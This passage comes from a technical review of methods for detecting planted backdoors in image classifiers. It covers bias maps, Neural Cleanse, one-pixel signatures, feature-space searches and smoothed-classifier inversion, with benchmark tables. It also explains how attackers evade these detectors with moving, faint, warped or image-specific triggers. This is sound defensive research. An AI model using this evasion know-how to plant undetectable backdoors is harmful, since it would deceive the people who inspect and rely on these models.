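A sound test has to answer this question before it measures the suspect. Berta and colleagues provide a useful template, although they were looking for semantic backdoors, in which the trigger is a natural image of an unrelated kind rather than an added pattern. In their scenario, a consumer protection authority orders a model from a training service. The authority supplies the data and knows the training recipe, so it can train its own models for comparison. Applied to bias maps, their procedure would look like this:

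1. Train a pool of clean models with the same data and recipe, changing only the random seeds. Train some backdoored models as well.
2. Choose a distance between two models A and B, such as the largest distance between their maps for any class.
3. Give each model θ a score equal to its median distance from the clean models, leaving out the model itself:

$$s(\theta) = \text{median}\{d(\theta, \theta_i) : \theta_i \text{ clean},\ \theta_i \ne \theta\}$$

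4. Find the threshold that best separates the clean models in the pool from the backdoored ones.
5. Flag the suspect if its score is above the threshold.

The median keeps one unusual clean model from distorting the score. For the fourth step, Berta and colleagues choose the threshold that maximises Youden's J, which is the share of backdoored models caught plus the share of clean models passed, minus one. J is 1 for a perfect threshold and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

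One method measured the distance between two models by comparing their responses to a set of images rather than their maps. The most reliable version used images generated from the models themselves and required the provider to use adversarial training, which makes a network resistant to small changes in its input. This version often separated clean and poisoned models completely. It needed fewer than 30 models, whereas two earlier detectors that learn to classify whole networks needed more than 1,000.

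An inspector who can't guess what kind of backdoor to train for could use only clean models and flag a suspect that scores higher than all of them. If the suspect is clean and was trained with the same recipe, its score is about equally likely to rank anywhere among theirs. With n clean models, the false-alarm rate is therefore roughly 1/(n + 1), or 5% for 19 models and 1% for 99. With only one reference model, Borji has no distances between clean models and can't estimate a false-alarm rate this way.

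A false-alarm rate of 5% can be too high when backdoors are rare. Suppose one downloaded model in 100 has a backdoor, and a test catches 95% of backdoored models and flags 5% of clean ones. Then only about 16% of the models it flags will have a backdoor.

### A signature made one pixel at a time

Another approach replaces the gradient steps with a direct measurement of each pixel's influence. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *One-Pixel Signature*, start from a constant image, usually black, and change one pixel at a time. For every pixel i and class k, they record the highest probability that any value v of that pixel produces:

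$$S_k(i) = \max_{v \in [0,1]} p(k \mid x_0 \text{ with pixel } i \text{ set to } v)$$

The result is one picture per class, like a set of bias maps, but the method needs only the model's output probabilities, not its weights. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 possible grey levels each, so the signature takes 200,704 predictions. This is about as much computation as Algorithm I needs with 1,000 starting inputs per class.

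Unlike a sign step, the signature preserves the strength of the evidence. In the backdoored four-pixel classifier, brightening the trigger pixel gives classes 7, 8 and 9 logits of 0, −3 and 5, so class 9 has a probability of 0.993. In the clean classifier, the probability of class 9 stays at 0.333. A stray weight of 0.01 on that pixel in the clean classifier raises the probability only to 0.336, so the pixel no longer looks like a trigger. But like the gradient on a blank image, the signature may miss a hidden unit that responds only when most of a patch is bright.

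Real signatures of clean and backdoored models can differ only slightly. When Huang and colleagues averaged the signatures of 300 clean and 300 backdoored MNIST networks, the highest value was 0.27 for the clean networks and 0.33 for the backdoored ones. They therefore trained another network to detect backdoors from the whole signature. They trained it on 300 clean models and 300 backdoored models with random patches as triggers, then tested it on another 300 of each, with Fashion-MNIST images as triggers. For ImageNet, the training and test sets each contained 100 clean and 100 backdoored models. Half of the test models were clean, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

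| Dataset | One-pixel signature, accuracy | Neural Cleanse, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.72% | 60.53% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.59% | 63.16% |
| German traffic signs | 88.47% | 60.71% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 88.69% | 54.42% |

These results are good evidence that the detector can recognise backdoors with unfamiliar trigger patterns, though all the triggers were patches and the models in each row shared one architecture. When the researchers trained the detector on two MNIST architectures and tested it on a third, accuracy fell to between 76.5% and 85.2%. The detector learns what is normal from the clean models in its training set, so this drop fits the earlier concern about the choice of reference.

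The method can work with fewer models. On MNIST, 25 clean and 25 backdoored models were enough for about 95% accuracy, while traffic signs needed 175 of each for 87%. Huang and colleagues then treated each class's picture as a separate training example, and 15 models of each kind gave the same accuracy as 300 had before. An inspector still has to train these models, which requires labelled data for the task.

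### Comparing a model's classes with one another

An inspector who can't train or find clean models can compare each class in the suspect model with the others. In a ten-class model with one target class, the other nine classes are unaffected, at least as targets. Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) made this idea popular and is the best-known example of trigger inversion, the search for a small pattern that makes the model assign many different images to one class.

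For each class t, Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel and determines how much of the image the pattern replaces:

$$x'_i = (1 - m_i)\,x_i + m_i\,\Delta_i$$

The search minimises the loss for class t over a set of clean images, plus a penalty on the size of the mask:

$$\min_{m,\Delta} \sum_x J(\theta, x', t) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

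The method adjusts λ during the search so that the pattern still makes the model classify more than 99% of the images as t. A bias map of 9 contains the digit's strokes as well as any trigger, but the size penalty removes every pixel that isn't needed to change the label. If the class has a planted trigger, a small mask is enough to change the label.

The method then tests whether one mask is unusually small. It finds the median size and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from that median. The anomaly index of class k, whose mask has size s_k, is

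$$a_k = \frac{|s_k - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes are normally distributed. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. Suppose the ten masks have sizes 12, 60, 65, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80, 85 and 90. The median is 73.5 and the MAD is 7.5, so the smallest mask has an index of 5.5 and the next smallest has an index of 1.2. The method uses the median and MAD instead of the mean and standard deviation because a single extreme value hardly affects them.

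In the tests, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, while the matching clean models stayed below 2. In the four models with BadNets-style patches, the recovered patterns were in the same location as the original triggers but somewhat smaller. For the 16-pixel square on MNIST, the recovered mask had a size of 12. In a face recognition model with a different kind of backdoor, the original trigger covered 3,481 pixels, while the recovered mask had a size of 311 and was in another part of the image. The search finds a small pattern that works, which isn't necessarily the one the attacker used.

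The threshold of 2 is easier to exceed by chance than it looks. If the mask sizes of clean classes followed a normal distribution, each class would have a 2.3% chance of having a mask small enough to raise an alarm. A clean model with ten classes would then have about a 21% chance of at least one alarm, and one with 43 classes would have a 63% chance. Real mask sizes can produce fewer alarms than this, as they did in the clean models of Wang and colleagues, but later tests found many false alarms. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, report that Neural Cleanse correctly passed clean models in 72% of trials on CIFAR-10, but in only 10% on a 40-class subset of TinyImageNet, a set of small colour photographs.

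How well Neural Cleanse catches backdoors also depends heavily on the test. In the benchmark by Yu, Fang and colleagues, it caught all 20 patch backdoors on MNIST without a false alarm. On CIFAR-10, with ten kinds of attack, it caught 53% and wrongly flagged 18% of clean models. Neural Cleanse's comparison between classes also fails when most classes are targets, because a small mask is then no longer unusual. Huang and colleagues found that it was right only about half the time on all-to-all backdoors, while their signature detector was right more than 95% of the time.

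### Suppressing a class's ordinary features

Some classes are naturally easier to reach than others. A clean class with very distinctive features can look like an outlier, or hide the real target by being just as extreme. Yang and colleagues propose Class Subspace Orthogonalization (CSO) to address this. CSO searches for evidence for each class while penalising the features the classifier normally uses to recognise it. This leaves little evidence for an ordinary class, but a target class can still be reached through its trigger.

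Suppose that in the four-pixel classifier, class 7 has a weight of 6 on its own pixel instead of 2, and the other backdoored weights stay the same. For each class, a detector looks for the image of length 1 that gives the highest logit. The maximum is 6 for class 7, 2 for class 8 and 5.4 for class 9, so the detector would wrongly suspect class 7. If the image may not use the class's own pixel, the three values become 0, 0 and 5, and the detector would identify class 9 as the target.

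Deep networks don't have one feature per class, so Yang and colleagues estimate the ordinary features from ten clean images of each class. They learn a mask that splits the output of the last convolutional layer in two. The features inside the mask should be enough to recognise the class, and those outside it should not. They then add a penalty to an existing detector whenever the features of its candidate image point in a similar direction to the clean images' features inside the mask.

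In Borji's method, the inspector uses the reference model's clean map of 9 to see which strokes belong to the digit. CSO gets this information from ten images instead of a second network.

The researchers added CSO to several detectors, including Neural Cleanse and MMBD. MMBD searches for the input that gives a class the largest lead over its nearest rival, and flags the model if one class can achieve an unusually large lead. The table shows how often each detector was right about CIFAR-10 models. For a backdoored model, it also had to name the correct target:

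| Models | MMBD | MMBD with CSO | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86% | 96% | 72% | 70% |
| Patch, all source classes | 82% | 92% | 90% | 100% |
| Patch, one source class | 66% | 96% | 94% | 90% |
| Patch, one source class, mixed labels | 40% | 70% | 48% | 66% |
| Warping (WaNet), one source class | 0% | 20% | 0% | 14% |
| Subtle colour changes (Bpp), all source classes | 0% | 36% | 0% | 18% |

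The mixed-label attack confines the backdoor to its source class by using triggered images of other classes with their correct labels. This made the patch much harder for every method in the table to detect.

CSO clearly helps MMBD, which previously had no way of using clean images. The benefit for Neural Cleanse is less consistent, and its false alarms on clean CIFAR-10 models did not decrease. All the percentages come from ten models per row, each tested with five random seeds, so one model accounts for ten percentage points. The attacks were also deliberately difficult to detect, because they altered the lowest share of training images that still gave an effective backdoor, which was only 0.1% for the patches. MMBD and its CSO version both caught far more backdoors when the share was higher.

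Contest results suggest that such detectors work less well on unfamiliar models. In *No Trust Issues Here*, Nafisi, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2025) describe their entry for the Rayan AI Contest, organised by Sharif University of Technology in Iran. Contestants had to classify hidden test models as clean or backdoored, using a small set of clean images and at most one minute per model. MMBD was right about 60% of the time. The team improved this to 78%, one point behind the winner.

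Their method also pushes toward each class in turn, but it changes the network's internal activations instead of the pixels. It feeds clean images through the network as far as an early layer, then adjusts the activations there to maximise the model's confidence in the chosen class. Starting from real images worked better than starting from random values. Each class gets a confidence score, which is reduced if other classes also respond strongly. The method then sets the highest score aside, fits an exponential distribution to the rest, and flags the model if a score as high as the maximum has a probability below 0.08.

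The 0.08 limit is a setting that happened to separate the contest's models well, and an inspector would have to calibrate it again for other models. It is not an 8% false-alarm rate. If the ten scores of a clean model followed the fitted distribution, the largest would cross the limit more than half the time because it is the largest of ten.

### Telling natural features from planted ones

A small pattern that makes a model assign many images to one class isn't always a planted trigger. For a clean model trained on animal photographs, the search may find an antler-like shape that makes the model classify other animals as deer. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) proposes recognising such cases by checking whether the pattern works through the same internal features that normally distinguish the two classes.

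One method starts with a pattern that another detector has found, such as one that makes the model classify cats as birds. It then finds the smallest set of feature maps (the outputs of a layer's filters) that accounts for the difference between cats with and without the pattern. Swapping these feature maps between the two groups must also swap the model's predictions. The method finds a second set in the same way for ordinary cats and ordinary birds. If the two sets largely overlap, the pattern consists of natural bird features and the detector probably raised a false alarm. If they don't, the model is likely to have a backdoor.

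The swap has to work in both directions because a pattern can make a classifier label a cat as a bird by hiding cat features instead of adding bird features. A test that only measured added bird features would wrongly flag this pattern as a planted trigger.

Liu and colleagues tested their method, EX-RAY, on 4,246 models. On models from three rounds of the TrojAI competition, it removed 78% to 100% of the original detector's false alarms but missed up to 30% more backdoors. On more complex attacks, such as triggers that look like reflections in a window, it was 80% to 88% accurate, compared with 50% to 70% for the other detectors they tested. EX-RAY needs only about ten clean images per class and no reference model. In principle, an inspector could copy a suspicious region from a bias map onto ordinary images and apply the same check.

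An attacker can try to defeat both EX-RAY and CSO by building the trigger from the target class's own features. Liu and colleagues used pieces of a dog photograph as triggers for the class "dog". EX-RAY detected every backdoored model when the piece was small, but only half of them when it was large. The large piece also made clean models classify 70% of other images as dogs, so an attacker would gain little from planting a backdoor with it. Yang and colleagues blended random parts of a dog's face into their images, and MMBD with CSO still detected the backdoor in at least 90% of trials.

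## What happens when the trigger moves, is faint or covers the whole image?

Bias maps work best when the trigger brightens the same few pixels in every image. Borji ran two further MNIST experiments with other kinds of trigger. In one, the patch appears in a different place in each image. In the other, the attacker changes the whole digit slightly instead of adding a patch.

### A patch that moves around

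Borji placed the moving patch at random positions in blank parts of the image, trying not to cover the digit. He planted backdoors for the same four source–target pairs as before and again made maps from 1,000 noise or data samples. For the 8→9 backdoor, the map of 9 had C-shaped patterns all over it. The plots of distance per class were spikier than with a fixed patch, and they revealed the affected classes only in some cases.

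A moving patch is harder to see because averaging the images spreads its brightness over many positions. Suppose each optimised image contains one white patch on a black background, placed at random in one of M separate positions. Each position is then white in one image out of M, so its average brightness is 1/M. With 25 positions, this is 0.04, or about 10 grey levels out of 256. A patch in a fixed position would have an average brightness of 1.

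Borji expected more samples to improve the maps. Extra samples would reduce the random error, but they can't restore the shape's brightness. The average at each position usually falls between 0.03 and 0.05 with 1,000 images and between 0.039 and 0.041 with 100,000, so the shape is still nearly black. An inspector can stretch the contrast to make it visible, but this also magnifies every other difference between the suspect and the reference model.

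A moving trigger also has less effect on the distance between maps. A seven-pixel patch in a fixed place contributes 2.6 to the Euclidean distance between two maps. Spread over 25 positions, the same patch changes 175 pixels by 0.04 each and contributes 0.53. If the two models' maps also differ by 0.1 at every pixel for unrelated reasons, the distance is 2.85 for the target class and 2.80 for the others. Searching small windows no longer helps, because the patch contributes about 0.1 in each 5 × 5 window, while the unrelated differences contribute 0.5.

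Borji's maps were clearer than this calculation suggests, since he could still make out C-shapes. This is probably because each of his optimised images contained several patches. A sign step changes all the pixels at once, so it can brighten the patch wherever the network would recognise it. If each image contained patches at 10 of the 25 positions, the average would be 0.4.

Looking at the optimised images one by one avoids the dilution, and Borji suggests analysing them in addition to the averages. Researchers studying human vision have the same problem when a target can appear in different places. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* describes a solution by Tjan and Nandy, who analysed the noise that covered the target on trials the observer got wrong, which ties the noise to a known location. An inspector could similarly let the gradient steps change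 only one small window, so that a patch can form only there.

An attacker can vary the pattern as well as the position. In *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020) gave each altered training image a new random pattern at a random permitted location. Their CIFAR-10 model was 92% accurate on clean images, compared with 92.4% for a model without a backdoor, and it assigned almost every triggered image to the target class. They report that Neural Cleanse failed to detect their backdoors. Averaging would hide such a trigger even if it stayed in one place, because random patterns average to a plain grey patch.

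Salem and colleagues also planted triggers for every class at once. In the simplest version, each class has its own region of the image, so an inspector could still learn something from the trigger's location. In their most advanced version, a second network generates patterns specific to each class, and these can appear anywhere.

### Doubled digits and faint nines

In his third experiment, Borji tried two less visible changes to the 8s he relabelled as 9. He either multiplied every pixel by 2 or added a randomly chosen 9 at a tenth of its brightness. The maps were not very clear, though the map of 9 seemed to differ from the reference more than the others. The distances supported this impression, but Borji wrote that this needed further investigation.

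The main problem with this test is that the backdoors hardly worked. Only a tiny fraction of the altered eights were classified as 9. This is understandable, since MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. If Borji clipped the doubled values to the valid range, doubling changed little except the grey edges of the strokes. If he didn't, the ink in the triggered images was brighter than 1, and the clip in the inspector's update would prevent the optimisation from reproducing it. The faint nines added at most 0.1 to any pixel, and the added digit was different each time.

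The false labels may explain the difference in the map of 9. Borji relabelled about a third of the eights. If the network can't distinguish the altered eights from the rest, it minimises the loss by giving every eight a probability of about 34% for 9 and 66% for 8. It still classifies them as eights, so the attack fails, but eights now raise its output for 9. This change could appear in the map even if the network had learnt no trigger.

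The experiment therefore provides little evidence about faint triggers that work. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) uses one such trigger in its tests, a white patch in the corner that the attacker blends into the image with a weight of 0.2, so that the patch is mostly transparent.

A faint patch in a fixed place is harder for a person to notice in the altered images than a bright one, but it should be just as easy to see in a bias map. A faint trigger needs stronger weights to work. In the four-pixel classifier, a trigger that brightens the fourth pixel by only 0.2 can turn an 8 into a 9 only if the fourth weight for 9 exceeds that for 8 by more than 10, compared with 2 for a trigger that brightens it by 1. The sign steps still turn the pixel fully white in the bias map.

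### Triggers with no region to find

Many later triggers have no small region that could stand out in a map. *TCAP* (2026) describes attacks that blend a whole picture into the image, add faint waves of light and dark, or alter the image's frequency components, which describe how quickly brightness varies across it. A blended picture or a fixed set of waves is the same in every image, so averaging should preserve it. But it would appear as a slight difference across the whole map, which an inspector could easily mistake for ordinary variation between models.

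Warping is harder to capture because it adds no pattern. In the best-known version, WaNet, the attacker bends the image slightly by shifting its pixels according to a smooth grid. A blank image doesn't change when warped. Suppose the warp moves everything one pixel to the right. Pixel 2 becomes brighter if the image has a stroke at pixel 1, but darker if the stroke is at pixel 2. Over many images these changes tend to cancel out, so there is no single picture of the trigger for a map to show.

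WaNet's training also makes the network respond to one specific warp. According to *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), 10% of the training images have the attacker's warp and the false label, while another 20% have randomly altered versions of the warp and keep their correct labels. The network therefore learns to ignore most other distortions.

The input-aware attack uses a generator network to produce a different trigger pattern for each image. The attack's designers checked whether one image's pattern also worked on another. The average of these patterns may not resemble any of them. Borji mentions in a footnote that an attacker could also rotate or blur the whole image, but he did not test this.

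### How pixel-based searches cope

Trigger inversion in pixel space relies on assumptions similar to those behind bias maps. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* found that inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the programme's rounds, but noted that it assumes a small, consistent trigger. Abbasi and colleagues warn that a detector tuned to compact patches can fail badly on blended, frequency-based or image-specific triggers.

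*GARD* (2026) isolates the effect of the trigger's shape. The experiment used BadCLIP, a backdoor attack on CLIP (a model that matches images with text), with "banana" as the target. The detector InverTune, which looks for the target by optimising a small patch, correctly identified "banana" with 76% of the predictions. The researchers then replaced the attacker's local patch with a pattern covering the whole image. The new trigger still worked on 94% of images, but InverTune wrongly chose "screen" with 73% of the predictions, which made the wrong answer look almost as convincing as the right one had.

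In *BAN* (2024), a paper named after its own detector, Xu, Liu and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10 models with three architectures. The table adds up their results for three of the methods. FeatureRE and BAN search among the network's internal features instead of its pixels. Each row covers 60 models:

| Models | Flagged by Neural Cleanse | Flagged by FeatureRE | Flagged by BAN |
|---|---|---|---|
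| Patch | 56 | 46 | 59 |
| Blended picture | 59 | 48 | 55 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 34 | 47 | 59 |
| Image-specific pattern | 0 | 37 | 59 |
| Subtle colour changes (Bpp) | 9 | 33 | 58 |
| No backdoor | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Neural Cleanse caught nearly all the triggers made by blending in a picture, although it looks for a small pattern. This is probably because a small part of the picture is enough to change the label if the search makes it more opaque. A pixel-based search can therefore sometimes find a trigger that covers the whole image. A change that differs from image to image is much harder to find, and Neural Cleanse missed every model with image-specific patterns. If bias maps behave similarly, they should be better at detecting blends than warps or image-specific triggers.

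### Searching in feature space

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) introduced FeatureRE in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*. They observed that even a trigger that looks different in every image must eventually have a similar effect inside the network, since the network gives all the triggered images the same label. In six kinds of backdoored network, the units that mattered most to the backdoor had similar values for most triggered images.

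They split the network at its last convolutional layer. The first part turns an image into features a, and the second turns the features into class scores. For each possible target class, they train a small image-to-image network to transform clean images. They also learn a mask m that selects a few features, and they replace the selected features of clean images with t, their average value in the transformed images:

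$$a'_i = (1 - m_i)\,a_i + m_i\,t_i$$

This has the same form as Neural Cleanse's formula, but it replaces features instead of pixels. The transformation can be a warp or a change that depends on the image, so it doesn't have to be a fixed pattern. Three limits keep the search from finding a trivial answer:

- The transformed images must stay close to the originals.
- The selected features must have nearly the same values in all the transformed images.
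- The mask may cover only about 5% of the features.

The method flags the model if the replaced features make it assign more than 80% of the clean images to the chosen class. The method needs ten clean images per class.

Wang and colleagues tested their method, FeatureRE, on CIFAR-10 models, training 20 with each kind of backdoor. K-Arm, the pixel-based method of Shen and colleagues, detected all 20 models with patches, but only nine with warps, two with image-specific triggers and none with colour filters. FeatureRE detected all 20 with patches, 18 with warps, 19 with image-specific triggers and 18 with colour filters. It wrongly flagged one of 20 clean models.

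FeatureRE did less well in the comparison by Xu and colleagues, catching 15 of 20 warps and 14 of 20 patches even on the same dataset and architecture. The researchers suggest that feature-space methods rely on the backdoor having prominent features, which patches often lack. When they kept only the features their own method had attributed to the backdoor, the loss on the true labels was 2.34 for a warp but 0.26 for a patch, which means the patch's features misled the network much less.

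BAN deals with this by disturbing the network's weights, using gradients to find small changes that raise the loss on clean images. In a clean network, the resulting errors spread over many classes, while in a backdoored network they tend to go to the target class. BAN also learns a mask that separates the features needed for correct classification from the rest. It then runs the disturbed network using only the remaining features and flags the model if the predictions concentrate in one class.

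BAN avoids a separate search for each class. It took about 56 seconds per model on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18 network, compared with 298 seconds for FeatureRE. But its evidence is a set of predicted labels, so it doesn't show where the trigger is or what it looks like.

Newer results suggest the problem is not solved. In the DFBScanner benchmark, Yu and colleagues found that FeatureRE caught 44% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 13% of the clean ones. On CIFAR-10, where six of the ten attacks used feature-space triggers, FeatureRE caught only 27%, about half the rate of Neural Cleanse.

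The benchmark also included three methods that resemble bias maps more closely, because they start from random noise and use gradients to look for abnormal classes. DF-TND caught 22% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. FREEEAGLE caught 38% and wrongly flagged 12%, while MMBD caught 39% and wrongly flagged 21%. These figures give only a rough idea of how bias maps would perform, because they combine all the trigger types and the methods produce scores instead of pictures.

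No published work appears to test bias maps on warps, image-specific patterns or whole-image blends that successfully trigger a backdoor. The models for such a test would be fairly easy to make. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* describes 200 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks for each of three triggers: a patch, a faint patch and a warp. Each network has a clean twin with the same architecture, settings and random seed, so only the training data differ. An inspector could compare the bias maps of each pair.

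## Does the method carry over to photographs and text, and can people read the maps?

Borji made all his maps from MNIST classifiers and left photographs for later work. MNIST is an unusually easy case. The digits are centred and roughly the same size, so the strokes that help a class fall on much the same pixels in every image, and averaging keeps their shape. The background is black, so a patch in the corner is the only thing that appears at those pixels.

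Photographs have neither advantage. A bird can be anywhere in the picture, so a network has to recognise wings in many positions, and pushing an image toward "bird" may produce fragments of wing all over it. The background also contains detail, so a clean model's map is unlikely to be dark where the trigger sits. These problems don't always hide the trigger, since Borji and Lin could see a patch in their white-noise maps for CIFAR-10.

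Images optimised on a photograph classifier also tend to look like noise. In the earlier linear example, changing 784 pixels by 0.1 each raised a score by 3.9. A standard ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values. With the same average weight, changing each value by 0.0005, about an eighth of one grey level, would raise the score about as much. Real networks aren't linear, but many tiny changes that form no shape can change their scores too. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) note in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* that the gradients of ordinary classifiers are often meaningless to people for this reason.

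### Choosing pixels from a fixed picture

One remedy is to prevent the optimisation from producing new colours. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Deep Nets Learn?*, start from a fixed picture, called a canvas, and look for a few of its pixels that represent a class y. When they paste these pixels onto images of other classes, the model should assign those images to y.

The canvas x_c can be plain white or a photograph. A mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel, blends it with an image x_n from another class:

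$$\tilde{x} = m\,x_c + (1 - m)\,x_n$$

The search changes only the mask, and minimises

$$L = -\log f_y(\tilde{x}) + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i m_i$$

where f_y is the probability of class y, n is the number of pixels and α is about 0.2. The first term is the cross-entropy loss for y, and the second keeps the mask small. Neural Cleanse uses nearly the same formula but optimises the pattern's colours as well.

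Every mask value starts at 0.5. At each step, the researchers blend the canvas with four images, compute the gradient, and move each mask value by 0.02 in the direction given by the gradient's sign. This is the same kind of step as Borji's, applied to the mask instead of the image. After five passes through the images, they keep only the pixels with the highest mask values, such as the top 1% or 5%. They repeat the search on several canvases and choose the pattern with the lowest loss.

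Because the colours are fixed, the recovered pattern may only approximate the trigger. A white canvas has no dark pixels to reproduce a chequered patch, and a photograph may not contain the right colours either.

### Small patterns, planted and natural

Zhao and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets patch, keeping 1% of the image, or about ten pixels. When the training images had not been randomly shifted, cropped or flipped, the recovered patterns were very close to the real trigger, though slightly out of place. When they had been, the recovered trigger differed more from the original in shape and position. Some patterns also had trigger-like pieces elsewhere in the image.

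To measure how well a pattern works, they divide the share of other classes' images that it sends to the class by the model's accuracy on real images of that class. They call this ratio predictive power. It can exceed 1 if the model often fails to recognise the real thing. When they planted a backdoor for each CIFAR-10 class in turn, the 1% patterns had high predictive power on the backdoored models. On clean models, patterns of the same size had almost none:

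| Share of the image kept | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean CIFAR-10 model, mean of 10 classes | 0.028 | 0.113 | 0.258 | 0.591 | 0.875 |
| Clean ImageNet model, mean of 50 classes | 0.000 | 0.056 | 0.322 | 0.701 | 0.936 |

A ten-pixel pattern that controls a CIFAR-10 classifier is therefore good evidence of a planted trigger. A larger pattern isn't, because natural patterns covering 10% of the image send over 80% of other CIFAR-10 images to the chosen class. Zhao and colleagues conclude that even clean networks may have "backdoors". Nobody planted these patterns, so they aren't backdoors in the usual sense, but an attacker could use them in much the same way.

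A second model can help distinguish a trigger from the ordinary features of a class. Patterns found on a clean model always worked on the backdoored one, but patterns found on the backdoored model did not work on the clean one. This makes sense because both models learnt the ordinary features, while only the backdoored model learnt the trigger. The test compares predictions instead of pixels, so the reference model probably doesn't need to share an ancestor with the suspect model, although it does need to for a clear comparison of bias maps.

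These results cover one simple kind of trigger. Zhao and colleagues leave more complex ones to further work.

### Why free optimisation drifted into the corners

Zhao and colleagues also let the optimisation change the canvas. They started from a photograph that the model confidently assigned to the class, then alternated between a few steps on the mask and a few on the colours. On CIFAR-10, the resulting patterns still contained parts of objects, such as a deer's antlers. On ImageNet, they contained nothing recognisable, and most of the chosen pixels were in the four corners of the image.

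The researchers' explanation is that the model has learnt least about the corners, so changes there can lower the loss most easily. This is plausible because photographers usually keep the subject away from the corners. The problem also resembles the stray weights in the empty corners of MNIST images.

The unreadable patterns often worked. For the ImageNet class "analog clock", predictive power was 0.667 with a free canvas and 0.711 with a fixed one, and for "bagel" it was 0.816 and 1.000. It fell sharply only for "tabby", from 0.547 to 0.164. The optimisation had mostly succeeded in lowering the loss, but people could no longer tell from the patterns what the model had learnt.

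The researchers found a similar gap when they optimised one small change to the whole image for each class, which is closer to what Borji does. When each colour value could change by at most 8 levels out of 256, these changes had about the same predictive power as the fixed-canvas patterns (0.607 against 0.623 on ImageNet). But they were much more abstract on ImageNet, while on CIFAR-10 they still showed some of the object's structure.

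Borji's maps come from free optimisation, so on a photograph classifier they may show where the model's output is easiest to change instead of what the model has learnt. Attackers also often put patches in corners, which makes this failure a particular problem and the reference model's map even more important. Zhao and colleagues ran the free-canvas test only on clean models, so it doesn't show whether the pixels would have moved to a planted trigger's location.

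### Clearer pictures from a noisy classifier

Another way to make the pictures readable is to change the classifier before computing its gradients. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter use a technique called Denoised Smoothing. They add random noise to several copies of an image, clean each copy with a separate denoising network D, and average the classifier's outputs F:

$$G(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F\big(D(x + \delta_i)\big), \qquad \delta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

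A change that depends on exact pixel values stops working when noise shifts them, so it adds little to the gradient of the average. But a trigger that the network still recognises through the noise affects the gradient consistently.

Sun and colleagues trained backdoored classifiers on ImageNet photographs, then altered images in large steps to push them away from their true class. With a classifier that distinguished pandas from airplanes, dense spots of colour appeared in the panda photographs, mostly in the trigger's colours. Clean classifiers produced far fewer spots. A person then cropped a suspicious region, or made a plain patch from one of its colours, and pasted it onto other images.

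The pasted patches often worked better than the real trigger. In a five-class BadNets model, the best patch sent 89.2% of test images to the target class, compared with 72.6% for the real trigger. Randomly cropped patches sent only 11%, so the person's choice of region mattered.

As with Neural Cleanse, the recovered pattern may not look like the attacker's trigger. When the researchers used a black-and-white trigger in the panda classifier, no distinctive colour appeared, because pandas are also black and white. Crops from very strongly altered images looked completely different from the real trigger but still reached 88.6%, compared with 75.8% for the trigger itself.

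### From one image, or a blank one

A later method pushes toward a chosen class, as Borji does, and starts from a single image. Sun and Kolter, in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, take 400 gradient steps toward the class on a smoothed classifier and limit the total size of the change. They tested this on four backdoored classifiers. The table gives the average attack success rate of each recovered pattern over ten starting images, when the target class is known:

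| Planted trigger | Original trigger | Neural Cleanse | Gradient steps, no smoothing | Gradient steps, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon (TrojAI) | 100% | 12.2% | 36.0% | 88.0% |
| 30 × 30 coloured square | 54.0% | 16.0% | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Nine pixels | 99.3% | 0% | 84.1% | 99.5% |
| One pixel | 79.7% | 0% | 84.9% | 99.5% |

Neural Cleanse normally uses many images, so testing it on one puts it at a severe disadvantage. The comparison with unsmoothed gradient steps is more informative about bias maps. For the two smallest triggers, unsmoothed steps usually found a change that worked, even though such changes tend to look like noise. Smoothing improved the success rate and made the patterns visible. The results with smoothing are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried eight combinations of noise level and size limit for each image and reported the best.

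The last column leaves out the denoiser, which turned out to be unnecessary. In the earlier study, smoothing without a denoiser had produced no obvious pattern. One likely reason is that Sun and colleagues had used a single, very high noise level, while Sun and Kolter also tried lower ones. The denoiser even did harm when the trigger was itself a patch of random noise, because it erased the trigger along with the added noise. Smoothing without a denoiser still recovered a working pattern in that case.

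The most encouraging result for Borji's method is that Sun and Kolter didn't need a photograph to reveal the nine-pixel trigger. They also started from pure white and pure black images, and both times a pattern appeared in the top left corner, where the trigger had been. Each pattern made the classifier assign every test image to the target class. A blank image can therefore reveal a small trigger in a 1,000-class ImageNet model, at least when the classifier is smoothed first.

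To find the target class, Sun and Kolter paste each class's pattern onto other images. In all four classifiers, only the pattern for the true target worked reliably. Testing every ImageNet class this way would be slow. With 40 noisy copies per step, 1,000 classes require 16 million gradient calculations for one starting image at one setting. Borji's Algorithm I needs 10 million with 1,000 starting images per class. Sun and Kolter note that ten copies are enough in most cases.

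The researchers judged the resemblance on only four classifiers, and they already knew what each trigger looked like. They did not report a test with independent observers.

### How often are people right?

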